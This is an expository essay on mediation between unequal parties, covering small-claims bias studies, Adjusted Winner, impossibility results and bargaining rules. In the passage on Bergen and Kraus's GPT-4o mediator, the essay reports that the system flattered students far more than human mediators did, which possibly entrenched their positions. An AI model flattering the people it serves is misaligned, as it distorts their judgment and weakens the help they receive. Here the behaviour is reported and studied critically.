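| Minority men | 55.3% | 39.8% | 68.7% | 66.4% |
| Minority women | 65.3% | 45.8% | 75.4% | 65.2% |

LaFree and Rack found that minority men who brought claims received 18 percentage points less than Anglo men in court and 31 points less in mediation. For minority women, the gap was 8 points in court and 25 in mediation. But the groups brought different kinds of cases. For example, minority claimants were less likely to be collecting commercial debts, and experienced parties with such claims tended to recover more. After adjusting for these differences, LaFree and Rack found no significant ethnic or gender gap in court. In mediation, minority men still received about 20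 points less than Anglo men. The gap for minority women was about 15 points but not statistically significant.

The mediators' ethnicity also seemed to matter. With two Anglo mediators, Anglo claimants received 71.5 percent of what they asked for and minority claimants 37.4 percent. With one Anglo and one minority mediator, the figures were 75.9 and 40.6 percent. With two minority mediators, Anglo claimants received 60.7 percent and minority claimants 49.5 percent, a gap that was not statistically significant. Each comparison included only 14 to 18 minority claimants, so the percentages are imprecise. Still, the idea that minority claimants simply cared less about money does not easily explain why the gap depended so much on who was mediating.

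LaFree and Rack suspect that respondents, mediators and claimants all contributed. Respondents made fewer concessions to minority claimants. Anglo mediators were more likely to treat an Anglo claimant's demand for money as fixed and a minority claimant's as negotiable. In one vandalism case, a Hispanic claimant had witnesses, and his Anglo neighbors had admitted most of the damage. The two Anglo mediators nevertheless described him as "rigid and authoritarian" and focused on helping the neighbors clarify what they wanted. Minority claimants also dropped their claims more often, in 16.7 percent of cases compared with 5.7 percent for Anglo claimants.

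Defenders of mediation can reply that money is an incomplete measure of a good outcome. Minority claimants settled for something other than money about twice as often as Anglos (26.1 against 12.5 percent), and they were more satisfied when their settlement included something substantial besides money. In a later book, Rack argues that Latinos and Anglos pursue money differently and do not all try to maximize their own gains at others' expense. But it isn't always clear whether a claimant wanted a different kind of settlement or gave in. The owner of a jewelry business asked an Anglo businessman to pay for a belt buckle he had damaged, and accepted a settlement without money. She said she was "very satisfied" with the outcome, but also that she had not been happy with it and had felt uncomfortable confronting him.

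Neil Vidmar argued that choosing court or mediation made little difference after accounting for how much respondents admitted owing at the start. By his account, consumers and tenants were as likely to get justice as their more powerful opponents in both settings. LaFree and Rack repeated their analysis with a measure based on Vidmar's. Most results were similar, but the gap for minority women in mediation became significant, so Vidmar's argument does not resolve the problem in Albuquerque.

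*Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* reports that earlier research found parties more likely to comply with mediated agreements than with court judgments, although the evidence for mediation's broader benefits was inconsistent. A smaller settlement may therefore be worth more to a claimant than a larger judgment if the defendant is more likely to pay it.

Critics of mediation may also overestimate how fair courts are. Lind, Huo and Tyler (1994) point out that American procedure relies heavily on the legal analyses of men of European descent and may not suit minorities or women. Results for Anglo women in Albuquerque did not support the fear that mediation would harm women. As claimants they received almost as much as Anglo men, and as respondents they paid less. LaFree and Rack caution that the results might differ in divorce or custody cases.

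The sample leaves out more than 90 mediations that ended without agreement, along with settlements that the researchers couldn't convert into money. People also chose whether to mediate, and claimants with lawyers were more likely to refuse. Even so, a gap of about 20 points remained for minority men although the mediators had training and instructions to stay out of the substance, so matching them would not be a very high standard for an AI mediator.

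### How negotiators react to suggestions

A mediator who suggests terms can help the parties find a trade, but the parties may not see the best trade as the fairest proposal. Conlon, Carnevale and Ross (1994), in *The Influence of 3rd-Party Power and Suggestions on Negotiation*, had people negotiate a simulated organizational dispute. Depending on the session, the third party suggested a deal with the highest possible value to both sides, an obvious compromise that favored them equally, a deal worth little to either, one that favored the participant, or one that favored the opponent. In other sessions, the third party made no suggestion or there was no third party.

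Integrative suggestions made the third party more acceptable to the negotiators, but compromises did more to create an appearance of fairness. Compromises also encouraged people to give reasons and propose exchanges. In the two-issue example, this suggests an even split worth 150 points to each party could look fairer than a trade worth 200 to each. Party 1 can see that it is giving up every unit of B, but may not be able to see how the trade affects Party 2. A mediator who proposes the trade may have to explain why it is both fair and efficient.

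Participants who received an unfavorable suggestion used more assertive messages and thought the third party was more biased than did those who received a favorable one. Complaints about bias are therefore unreliable evidence of it. A stronger party may object to a fair proposal that gives it less than it expected, and a weaker party may accept a poor compromise because it looks balanced.

The experiment also varied whether the third party could impose a settlement. This affected how powerful the negotiators felt and whether they wanted the third party involved, but had little effect on their offers. Giving a mediator the authority to decide may therefore help negotiators less in finding trades than one would expect.

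Third parties can miss trades for reasons unrelated to the issues. In *How the Quality of Third Parties' Settlement Solutions Are Affected*, observers who watched videotaped negotiations recommended the most efficient settlements when the negotiators got along and their friendliness seemed genuine. If mediators react the same way, hostile parties, who most need help, may get poorer suggestions. An AI mediator could have the same weakness if angry messages distracted it from the parties' priorities.

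However, mediation doesn't always change how the parties divide the gains. *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes* compared property sales negotiated with an agent, with a mediator and with no intermediary. Agents raised both the selling price and the rate of impasse, while mediators did not affect the price. These results are consistent with the different jobs agents and mediators do, but they don't show what happens when one party is much weaker.

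### The dilemma of neutrality

A mediator can have ties to one side and still behave evenhandedly. Carnevale and Choi suggest that mediators who are closer to one party are especially effective when they act evenhandedly. But when the parties are unequal, they may disagree about what evenhanded behavior is. Svensson writes that in civil wars, treating both sides alike can leave the weaker one at a disadvantage, while trying to make them more equal can look like favoring the weaker side. When Norway mediated in Sri Lanka, it supported the Tamil Tigers' ability to take part in the peace process. Svensson considers this support necessary, but it made the Sinhalese majority see Norway as partial to the rebels.

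*Disputing neutrality* examines an ordinary small-claims hearing in which a party accused the mediator of bias. It shows how useful techniques, such as summarizing a party's story or helping someone speak up, can seem partial when the mediator uses them more for one side than the other.

LaFree and Rack warn against mediators ignoring imbalances for the sake of neutrality. They recommend training mediators to notice their assumptions about whose monetary claims are legitimate. They also want mediators to explain the alternatives to a settlement, challenge respondents who refuse to negotiate, and stop pressing for agreement when the negotiation is too unequal. Robert Baruch Bush and Joseph Folger go further, arguing that mediation should aim mainly to clarify the parties' interests rather than to settle the dispute. This would reduce the pressure on a weaker party to sign, but might leave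 that party without a deal it needs.

The two-issue example shows why no form of help is neutral in its effects. Suppose the parties are about to sign the deal that gives 279 points to Party 1 and only 42 to Party 2. If the mediator says nothing, Party 2 ends up barely above its fallback. If the mediator points out that a trade could give each party 200, Party 1 stands to lose 79 points and may call the mediator biased. Showing both parties the same list of possible deals would treat them equally, but only Party 2 would have a reason to welcome it. The mediator could announce before the talks that it will always provide such a list, so that Party 1 at least knows it was not singled out. But a party that expected to be stronger might then choose a different mediator.

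## How a mediator learns preferences and searches for trades

A mediator can't show the parties a list of possible deals until it knows roughly what each deal is worth to them. People rarely put numbers on this, and they may have reasons to misstate it. A mediator can question them, give them a form to fill in, or show them a series of proposals and ask which they prefer. A stronger party can gain from each method in a different way.

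### Learning what the parties want

Many mediators do little of this work before the first joint session. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34 percent skipped substantive talks with the parties beforehand in civil cases and 61 percent in family cases. Bergen and Kraus built an automated mediator for this preparatory stage and compared it with professional human mediators.

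Their system has four parts, all running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well behind the best. One part talks with the party. Another uses 11 measures to estimate the party's priorities, mood and attitude. A third reviews each message before it goes out, and the fourth writes a summary for the human mediator who will run the joint session. The system asks questions and avoids suggesting terms.

Thirty-eight students each prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked with the AI system and 18 with a human mediator, for eight to ten minutes. The AI system inferred the students' preferences more accurately, with a root-mean-square error (a measure of the typical miss that counts large misses more heavily) of 0.61, against 0.95 for the human mediators. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose significantly in both groups.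 The comparison was slightly uneven, because the human mediators had to converse and judge preferences at the same time, while the AI system had a separate part that only judged preferences.

The system also flattered people. Bergen and Kraus found affirming content in 36.6 percent of its messages, compared with 18.9 percent of the human mediators' messages, and students often complained that it was "too positive". Students rated the three issues as slightly more important after talking with the system (up 0.20 on a five-point scale) and less important after talking with a human mediator (down 0.36). Bergen and Kraus read the increase as a sign of entrenchment, since a party that cares more about every issue after preparation is willing to trade away less. But we can't tell from the study whether the flattery caused the change.

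For a second study with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus instructed the system to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask how the roommates might see things. They also made the reviewing part stricter, and it rejected 22.2 percent of messages, up from 2.6 percent. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 percent. Students still became more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. Bergen and Kraus suspect that people used to agreeable chatbots may find a more challenging one jarring. They do not report importance ratings for this group, so it is unclear whether the changes also made the students more flexible.

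Neither study went on to a negotiation. The system could not have found a trade by itself, because it talked to only one party and had no information about what the roommates wanted. Someone would still have to compare the parties' priorities. The study also didn't compare errors across different kinds of people. If such a system estimated fluent speakers' preferences more accurately than hesitant speakers', it would tend to find the trades that mattered to the fluent speakers, and its average error would not reveal this.

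The answers must also be in a form that a program can compare. *AutoMed* (Chalamish and Kraus, 2010) tested two forms on 24 pairs of students negotiating a job contract. One student in each pair divided 100 points among the issues and gave numerical weights to the possible terms, while the other only ranked them. Ranking took about three and a half minutes and scoring about five. The students found ranking easier and thought it captured their preferences more accurately, even though a ranking leaves out how much more a person wants one thing than another.

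Chalamish and Kraus's program fills that gap by assuming equal steps between ranked options. If a job candidate gives salary an importance of 5 and ranks three possible salaries, the salaries score 0, 2.5 and 5. In one of their examples, a candidate compares two deals. The first has the middle salary, the best pension and a seven-hour day, and the second has the top salary, the middle pension and a nine-hour day. Chalamish and Kraus score the first deal at 9.17 and the second at 8, but they leave out the 1.5 points that their formula gives for the middle pension. With those points, the second deal scores higher, at 9.5. The candidate's rankings aren't enough to determine which deal is better, so a mediator that relies on them may be wrong about which deals lie on the Pareto frontier.

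### Revising a single draft

Mediators can also search without scores. In the early 1980s, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described one such method, the single negotiating text. The mediator writes a draft, each side says what is wrong with it, and the mediator revises it until no further change would help both. American mediators worked this way with Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978. The parties only have to say whether each new draft is better than the last, without putting a number on anything or making offers to each other.

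The result of the search depends heavily on the first draft. In the two-issue example, a draft that splits both issues in half leads through successive swaps to the trade worth 200 points to each party. But if Party 1 supplies the first draft and gives itself 90 units each of A and B, that draft is worth 270 points to Party 1 and 30 to Party 2. The parties can still swap Party 2's ten units of A for ten units of B, which raises the scores to 280 and 40. After that, no change helps both parties, so the search stops. Party 2 ends up with no more than its fallback, even though each revision helped both parties.

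Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, study a mediator that knows only which way each party would most like to move the current proposal. It can estimate this direction from yes-or-no questions about small changes. In their toy example, two parties must agree on a number *x* between 0 and 1. Party 1 wants 0 and Party 2 wants 1, and each party's dissatisfaction is the square of its distance from what it wants:

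- Party 1: *x*²
- Party 2: (1 − *x*)²

The parties are in mirror-image positions, so 0.5 is the natural fair answer. But if the mediator adds their preferred directions together with equal weight, the proposal never moves, because at every point between 0 and 1 one party wants to go left and the other right. A first draft of 0.8 therefore stays at 0.8, which leaves Party 1 with a dissatisfaction of 0.64 and Party 2 with 0.04. Party 2 could secure this result by writing the first draft. Gupta and colleagues note that two earlier methods, which look for changes that both sides would welcome, also stop wherever they start in this example.

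Their remedy is to give more weight to whichever party is further from its ideal. At 0.8, Party 1 is 0.8 away from what it wants and Party 2 only 0.2 away, so the proposal moves left. With a step size of *s*, each revision is:

new *x* = *x* + *s*[(0 − *x*) + (1 − *x*)] = *x* + *s*(1 − 2*x*)

If *s* is 0.25, the proposal moves from 0.8 to 0.65, then to 0.575, and continues toward 0.5. It would also approach 0.5 if it started at 0.1. For more complicated problems, Gupta and colleagues prove that the method settles on deals that the parties cannot jointly improve, if their preferences are smooth and have a single, suitably shaped peak.

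The method also resists exaggeration by a party that overstates how strongly it feels without changing which outcomes it prefers, because that party still gives the same directions. In a simulation with ten agents, Gupta and colleagues inflated the scores of five in this way. The results of two standard bargaining rules that rely on numerical scores shifted toward the exaggerators, while the new method's result did not change.

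A party could still lie about its ideal. Suppose *x* could go above 1 and Party 2 claimed to want 2. The two pulls would then balance at 1, which is what Party 2 actually wanted. The update rule also ignores fallbacks. If Party 1 could get an outcome as good as 0.4 elsewhere, it would refuse 0.5, and the search would end in an impasse. The number of questions is also a practical obstacle. When Gupta and colleagues replaced exact directions with comparisons in a simulated investment problem, they tried up to 10,000 comparisons per investor at every step. Accuracy improved with more comparisons, but few people would answer even a hundred.

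### Working from both sides' offers

When a mediator starts from both sides' offers, neither side has sole control of the first draft. AutoMed, the program Chalamish and Kraus built around their ranking method, ranks every possible deal by each party's estimated preferences. It drops deals that either party likes less than the status quo and favors those with the highest combined ranking, breaking ties toward the more even deal. During the talks, it considers only deals that each side would prefer to the other's latest offer. Either side may refuse its proposals. If the parties reach a deal that AutoMed could improve for both, it suggests the improvement, and the original deal stands unless both accept the change.

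Chalamish and Kraus had 82 students negotiate a tobacco treaty as Great Britain and Zimbabwe, with five issues and 432 possible deals. The talks could last up to 14 two-minute periods. Delay saved Britain money and cost Zimbabwe money. Chalamish and Kraus describe Britain as the stronger negotiator, with less to lose.

| | With AutoMed | Without a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that reached full agreement | 21 of 21 | 15 of 20 |
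| Average period in which talks ended | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| Britain's satisfaction (1–10) | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Zimbabwe's satisfaction (1–10) | 6.7 | 6.6 |

This is one of the few human trials of an automated mediator in which one side was clearly stronger. AutoMed helped pairs agree, and sooner, though only seven of the 21 pairs accepted a deal it had proposed. Oddly, nearly all the extra satisfaction was Britain's, although quick agreement should have helped Zimbabwe most. Chalamish and Kraus attribute the difference to Britain's favorable position. They report the players' satisfaction but not the value of each side's deal, so their results can't show whether the terms themselves favored Britain.

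It also can't show whether AutoMed finds integrative trades like those in the two-issue example, because the two countries ranked the issues in the same order of importance, which ruled such trades out. Chalamish and Kraus expect the program to handle these trades but leave testing that for later. The experimenters also supplied the countries' preferences directly, so AutoMed didn't have to learn them.

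AutoMed looks for middle ground between the latest offers, so it favors a party that refuses to soften its position, a weakness Chalamish and Kraus acknowledge. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units and each demands 90. The midpoint gives them 50 each. If Party 2 lowers its demand to 60 and Party 1 doesn't move, the midpoint becomes 65 for Party 1 and 35 for Party 2. A party with a good fallback can hold out like this more easily than one that is losing money every minute. A mediator could reduce this advantage by ignoring offers once it had learned the parties' preferences, but it would then depend even more on those preferences being accurate.

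A program can list every deal when there are only five issues, but a contract with 100 yes-or-no clauses has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ versions. The value of one clause may also depend on others, as the value of a delivery date depends on the quantity ordered. Some earlier mediators sampled possible contracts, occasionally accepting a worse one to avoid getting stuck. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (Robu and Klein, 2025) instead divides the problem into clusters of closely linked issues. In one example, six issues connect five clusters of 20 issues each. For each of the 64 possible combinations of the connecting issues, the program finds the best terms within each cluster separately. That takes about 335 million evaluations, which a computer can manage.

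Robu and Klein look for the deal with the largest combined value and assume it will come with a payment between the parties. The search therefore sets the total value, and the payment determines how the parties divide it. If the values are in money, the search also gives more weight to whoever can pay more. For example, a tenant who badly needs a clause might still offer less to keep it than the landlord would pay to remove it.

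### Spreading points and misreporting them

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor's Adjusted Winner procedure is among the best-known formal methods for finding trades. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (2015) lists divorces, border conflicts, water disputes and debate formats among the procedure's proposed uses. New York University patented the procedure and licensed it to a law firm.

Each party privately divides 100 points among the issues according to how much it values winning each one. Each issue first goes to the party that gave it more points. If one party is then ahead, it hands over issues, or fractions of them, until both have the same number of points by their own counts. It starts with the issue on which their valuations are closest in proportion, because moving that one loses the least value. If both parties report honestly, the result lies on the Pareto frontier, they are equally well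 off by their own scores, and neither prefers the other's share.

In the two-issue example, if both parties fill out their short private forms honestly, Party 1 assigns about 67 points to A and 33 to B, and Party 2 does the reverse. The procedure then awards A to Party 1 and B to Party 2. Each party gets about 67 points, so no transfer is necessary.

Now suppose Party 1 knows what Party 2 will report. It claims to value A at only 34 and B at 66. It still wins A, because 34 beats Party 2's 33, and it still loses B, because 66 falls just short of 67. But on paper Party 1 now has 34 points and Party 2 has 67, so Party 2 must give up a fraction *p* of B to make them equal:

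34 + 66*p* = 67(1 − *p*), so *p* = 33/133, or about 25 percent

| | Party 1 | Party 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True points after honest reports | 67 | 67 |
| Reported points after Party 1's false report | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| True points after Party 1's false report | 75.2 | 50.4 |

Party 1 gains about 8 points from the false report, and Party 2 loses nearly 17. An observer who saw only the forms would conclude that the procedure had treated the parties equally. The false report works like the recruiter's tactic of hiding a shared preference for a city in order to "concede" it later.

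The trick depends on accurate information about Party 2's report. If Party 2 reports 35 for A and 65 for B, only two points away from what Party 1 expected, then Party 2 wins A and Party 1 wins B. After the transfer, Party 1 keeps about three-quarters of B, which is worth 25 points to it, compared with about 66 if it had reported honestly. A party that knows its opponent's priorities exactly can therefore exploit the procedure, but one that is guessing takes a large risk. A mediator that leaks one party's points gives the other an advantage, just as a leak would in negotiation between people.

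Both parties can also lose if each misreports its preferences while expecting the other to be honest. Suppose Party 1 reports 34 and 66 while Party 2 reports 66 and 34. Each then wins the issue it cares less about and gets 33 points instead of 67, even though the forms show 66 points each. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* examines the case where both parties report strategically, and identifies conditions under which they can reach a pair of reports that neither would want to change.

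A conversational AI mediator that didn't use a form would still have to estimate people's priorities from what they said, and a party could exaggerate in conversation too. The experiments so far don't show whether lying to a language model is easier or harder than lying on a form. Bergen and Kraus's students had no reason to lie because they had no opponent to deceive.

### What private information makes impossible

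A better procedure can limit the damage from false reports, but there is a limit to what any procedure can do. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about a seller who owns something and a buyer who may want it. Each privately knows what the item is worth to him or her. The two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a sale makes sense. Under these conditions, no procedure can do all of the following:

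- bring about a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and only then
- make honest reporting each party's best choice, given that the other is honest
- leave both parties willing to take part, whatever their values
- pay for itself, without money from outside

A buyer gains by claiming a low value and a seller by claiming a high one. Suppose the item is worth 60 to the buyer and 40 to the seller. A mediator could remove this incentive by charging the buyer whatever the seller reported and paying the seller whatever the buyer reported, since neither could then improve its own price by lying. But the buyer would pay 40 and the seller would receive 60, so someone else would have to supply the missing 20. The theorem shows that no cleverer scheme avoids a shortfall on average.

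Therefore, no mediator, human or machine, can guarantee that the parties make every worthwhile deal without a subsidy. If the buyer's and seller's values are both equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. This procedure captures about 84 percent of the possible gains but completes only slightly more than half of the sales that would have benefited both parties.

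More computing power does not help with this, because the obstacle is the parties' incentives rather than the difficulty of the search. Better evidence can help. If a mediator could establish that the buyer's value was above 50 and the seller's below it, both would always gain from trading at a fixed price of 50. People may also be more honest than the theorem assumes. It describes what a mediator can guarantee when everyone reports strategically, which is a harder condition than many real disputes present.

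### A mediator that hides weakness

A mediator who can offer only confidentiality might still do better than direct talks. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) analyzes a dispute in which each side privately knows whether it is strong or weak. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) turns this dispute into a game for students, and its numbers make the theory easier to follow.

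Two players have 100 points to divide. If they don't agree, they fight, which destroys 30 points. A strong player who fights a weak one takes the remaining 70, and equally matched players get 35 each. In one version of the game, each player has an even chance of being strong. Each player privately tells the mediator whether they are strong or weak, and the mediator responds according to a fixed program that everyone knows.

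| What the players report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 70 for the strong player and 30 for the weak one with probability 5/8, otherwise 50 each |
| Both strong | Recommends 50 each with probability 1/2, otherwise quits, which leads to a fight |

The mediator's threat to quit removes a weak player's incentive to lie. A weak player who tells the truth gets 50 against another weak player and an average of 37.5 against a strong one, or 43.75 overall. A weak player who pretends to be strong gets an average of 62.5 against a weak player but only 25 against a strong one, because half the time the mediator quits and the liar gets nothing. The overall average is again 43.75.

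The mediator sometimes recommends 50 each to an unequal pair so that the strong player doesn't learn that the opponent is weak. A strong player who knew this would reject 50 and fight for 70. But a strong player who receives a recommendation of 50 can't tell whether the opponent is weak (with probability 3/7) or strong (4/7). Fighting would yield an average of 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50, so the player has no reason to refuse. This secrecy gets the weak player 50 points in some cases where openly admitting weakness would have brought only 30.

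Hörner and colleagues prove that such a mediator can prevent as many fights as an arbitrator who can impose terms. In this game, the arbitrator would give the strong player 62.5 points and the weak one 37.5, and the mediator's mixture of recommendations averages to the same amounts. The mediator aims only to prevent fights, but all the gains go to weak players. A weak player can expect 43.75 points from mediation, compared with 17.5 from fighting, while a strong player can expect 52.5 from either.

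This result holds only if the mediator can keep secrets and will actually walk away when the program requires it. Without that commitment, Hörner and colleagues find, mediation may be no better than direct talks. The result also depends on what the parties are hiding. They note that mediation has no advantage in a similar model by Fey and Ramsay, where each side's secret is its own cost of fighting rather than its strength.

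Casella and colleagues ran 12 sessions with 12 participants each, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. The participants played 20 rounds in which they sent messages directly to each other and 20 in which a computer mediated. A screen displayed the mediator's program throughout the mediated rounds. In half the sessions, each player had only a one-in-three chance of being strong, and the mediator used a different program, which quit whenever both players claimed to be strong and never hid that an opponent was weak.

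| | Even chance of being strong: direct talks | Even chance: computer mediator | One-in-three chance: direct talks | One-in-three chance: computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it | 31% | 57% | 30% | 64% |
| Pairs that avoided a fight | 57% | 55% | 49% | 46% |
| Best result in theory with this mediator | – | 87.5% | – | 77.8% |

As the theory predicts, confidentiality led about twice as many weak players to admit their weakness, but the extra honesty didn't reduce fighting. When other participants acted as mediators without a program to follow, the share of pairs that avoided a fight was even lower, at 50 and 40 percent.

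Part of the explanation is that many weak players still claimed to be strong, so the mediator quit more often than it would have with honest reports. The rest of the explanation is mainly that strong players turned down equal shares. In the version with an even chance of being strong, those who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the 50-point recommendations they received. The program had left them exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting, so a small change could make rejection the better choice. If a fifth of weak players lie, a recommendation of 50 is slightly more likely to involve a weak opponent, which raises the average value of fighting from 50 to about 50.6. Casella and colleagues found that participants generally lost little by departing from their best strategies, but together these choices caused many fights.

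Casella and colleagues describe a less fragile program, in which a few lies no longer give honest players a reason to reject the recommendations. It always recommends 70 and 30 to an unequal pair, and recommends 50 each to two strong players only a fifth of the time. In theory it avoids 80 percent of fights instead of 87.5 percent, but they did not test it with participants. A weak player's expected score would fall from 43.75 to 40, and a strong player's would rise from 52.5 to 54, because the recommendations would no longer conceal who is weak.

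## Choosing among efficient agreements

One of Casella and colleagues' two programs was slightly better for weak players and the other for strong ones. A mediator faces the same kind of choice even when both parties have told the truth and the search for trades is complete. In the two-issue example, with fallbacks of 160 points for Party 1 and 40 for Party 2, the efficient deals that both would accept range from 160 points for Party 1 and 220 for Party 2 to 280 and 40. More searching can't determine which of these deals to choose. The mediator needs a rule, and choosing one means deciding how much a better fallback should count.

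### Four rules

Four well-known rules all pick deals in which Party 1 gets all of A. If Party 1 also gets *b* units of B, the scores are:

- Party 1: 200 + *b*, a gain of 40 + *b* over its fallback
- Party 2: 200 − 2*b*, a gain of 160 − 2*b*

The simplest rule picks the deal with the largest total score. The total is 400 − *b*, which is highest when *b* is 0, so each party gets 200. The argument for this rule is that any other choice wastes value, since moving a unit of B to Party 1 gives it one point and takes two from Party 2. People who expect many disputes, sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other, would do best on average if mediators always used it. But the rule doesn't account for fallbacks. If Party 1 could get 210 points elsewhere, the rule would still give each party 200, and Party 1 would reject the deal.

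In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, took a different approach. His solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks:

(40 + *b*)(160 − 2*b*) = 6,400 + 80*b* − 2*b*²

The product of the parties' gains is largest when *b* is 20. Party 1 then has 220 points, a gain of 60, and Party 2 has 160, a gain of 120. Moving one more unit of B would add 1 point to Party 1's gain and take 2 points from Party 2's. These changes are the same proportion of each party's gain, so the product stops rising there.

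Nash justified the formula by listing conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and showing that only this formula meets them all. The deal must be efficient, and parties in identical positions must get identical results. Rescaling a party's points must not change which deal is selected, and neither must removing deals that were not selected.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from a different set of conditions and arrived at a different rule. It gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain, meaning the most it could gain while the other side still accepted. Party 1's best gain is 280 − 160 = 120, and Party 2's is 220 − 40 = 180:

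(40 + *b*)/120 = (160 − 2*b*)/180, so *b* is about 28.6

Party 1 gets about 229 points and Party 2 about 143, which is 57 percent of the best possible gain for each.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule replaces Nash's last condition with the requirement that a party never lose when the available deals improve for it. Suppose two parties could each gain at most 100 points, and the best balanced deal gives each a gain of 75. If someone then thinks of a deal worth 100 to Party 1 and 70 to Party 2, the Nash solution switches to it, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, and Party 2 loses 5 points. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead recommends mixing the new deal with others so that each party gains about 77.

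A drawback of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is that its result can depend on deals nobody intends to sign. If a regulation capped Party 1's score at 240 in the two-issue example, Party 1's best possible gain would fall from 120 to 80. The rule would then recommend about 216 points for Party 1 instead of 229, while the Nash recommendation would stay at 220.

The fourth rule gives both parties the same number of points above their fallbacks. Setting 40 + *b* equal to 160 − 2*b* makes *b* 40, so Party 1 gets 240 and Party 2 gets 120. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) study a family of rules built on the same idea, that people who cooperate should be compensated equally for it. This rule also makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible.

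| Rule | Party 1 | Party 2 | Gains over fallback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 200 | 200 | 40 and 160 | 400 |
| Nash | 220 | 160 | 60 and 120 | 380 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 228.6 | 142.9 | 68.6 and 102.9 | 371.4 |
| Equal gains | 240 | 120 | 80 and 80 | 360 |

All four deals are efficient. Equal gains is the best rule here for the stronger party, although it sounds the most evenhanded. Party 2 has a poor fallback and more to gain from the trade, so equalizing the gains takes points away from it.

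The rules disagree only because Party 1 has the better fallback. Keeping Party 2's fallback at 40 and varying Party 1's gives these scores for Party 1:

| Party 1's fallback | Largest total | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 213.7 | 220 |
| 160 | 200 | 220 | 228.6 | 240 |

With the same figures, if Party 1 bluffs and convinces the mediator that its fallback is 160 when it is really 100, it gets 20 extra points under Nash or equal gains and about 15 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Party 2 loses two points for each extra point Party 1 gets.

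### Comparing one party's points with another's

Adding the parties' points, or calling their gains equal, assumes that a point is worth the same to both. Suppose Party 2 multiplies all its numbers by three, so that it values A at 3 points a unit, B at 6 and its fallback at 120. Its preferences haven't changed, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still pick the same deals, but the rules based on total points and equal gains pick different ones.

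With Party 2's inflated numbers, giving Party 2 everything produces the largest total. If the mediator considers only deals that Party 1 would accept, Party 1 gets exactly its fallback of 160 points. Under the equal-gains rule, Party 2's gains look large, so Party 1 gets about 263 points and Party 2 gets about 74 on its original scale. Exaggerating how much everything matters helps a party under the largest-total rule and hurts it under the equal-gains rule.

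A mediator can put the parties' preferences on a common scale, as Adjusted Winner does by giving each party 100 points to distribute. This prevents the crudest exaggeration, but it can't show that ten points matter as much to a wealthy company as to a tenant who may lose a home.

The Nash solution can be seen as choosing a scale automatically, even though it seems to avoid the problem. If we halve Party 2's points, the equal-gains rule selects the Nash deal, which gives Party 1 220 points and Party 2 160 on the original scale. That deal also ties for the largest total on the new scale. So a mediator who uses the Nash solution acts as though two of Party 2's points were worth one of Party 1's. This rate comes from the available trades and doesn't measure how much either party needs them.

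The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) concludes that no rule is clearly best, since each fails some condition that seems reasonable. It adds that many philosophers think favoring one scale brings moral judgments into the numbers. A mediator that calls its recommendation "optimal" leaves those judgments unstated.

### The trumpeter and the pianist

The dispute over whether fairness should reflect bargaining power goes back to the philosopher Richard Braithwaite's lecture *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). In his example, Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live in adjoining flats and can hear each other play. Braithwaite asked how an arbitrator should divide the evenings between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives each man's preferences on a scale from 0 (worst outcome) to 1 (best).

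| What happens in an evening | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

If they can't agree, both play. This is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew considers silence worse. Disagreement therefore hurts Matthew less, which gives him what philosophers call a threat advantage. Braithwaite awarded Matthew 26 of the 43 evenings and Luke 17.

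The four rules can be applied to the same figures. If Matthew plays on a fraction *m* of the evenings, Luke's average score is 1 − *m*/2 and Matthew's is 2/9 + 7*m*/9.

| Rule | Matthew's evenings | Luke's evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 43 | 0 |
| Nash | 40 | 3 |
| Equal gains | 30 | 13 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 27 | 16 |
| Braithwaite's award | 26 | 17 |

In the two-issue example, the largest total was the worst of the four rules for the stronger party and equal gains was the best. Here the largest total is the best for Matthew, and the Nash solution also gives him far more than equal gains does. A mediator therefore can't rely on any one of these rules to protect the weaker party in every case.

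Braithwaite's award also equalizes gains, but only after converting one man's points into the other's. According to Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite set the conversion rate by assuming that each man would benefit equally by switching from the strategy that best protected himself to the one that most limited his neighbor, while the neighbor stayed cautious. With the figures above, one of Luke's points counts as five-sixths of one of Matthew's. Suppes admired the project but doubted that two people in a real arbitration would accept a result because of such geometrical arguments.

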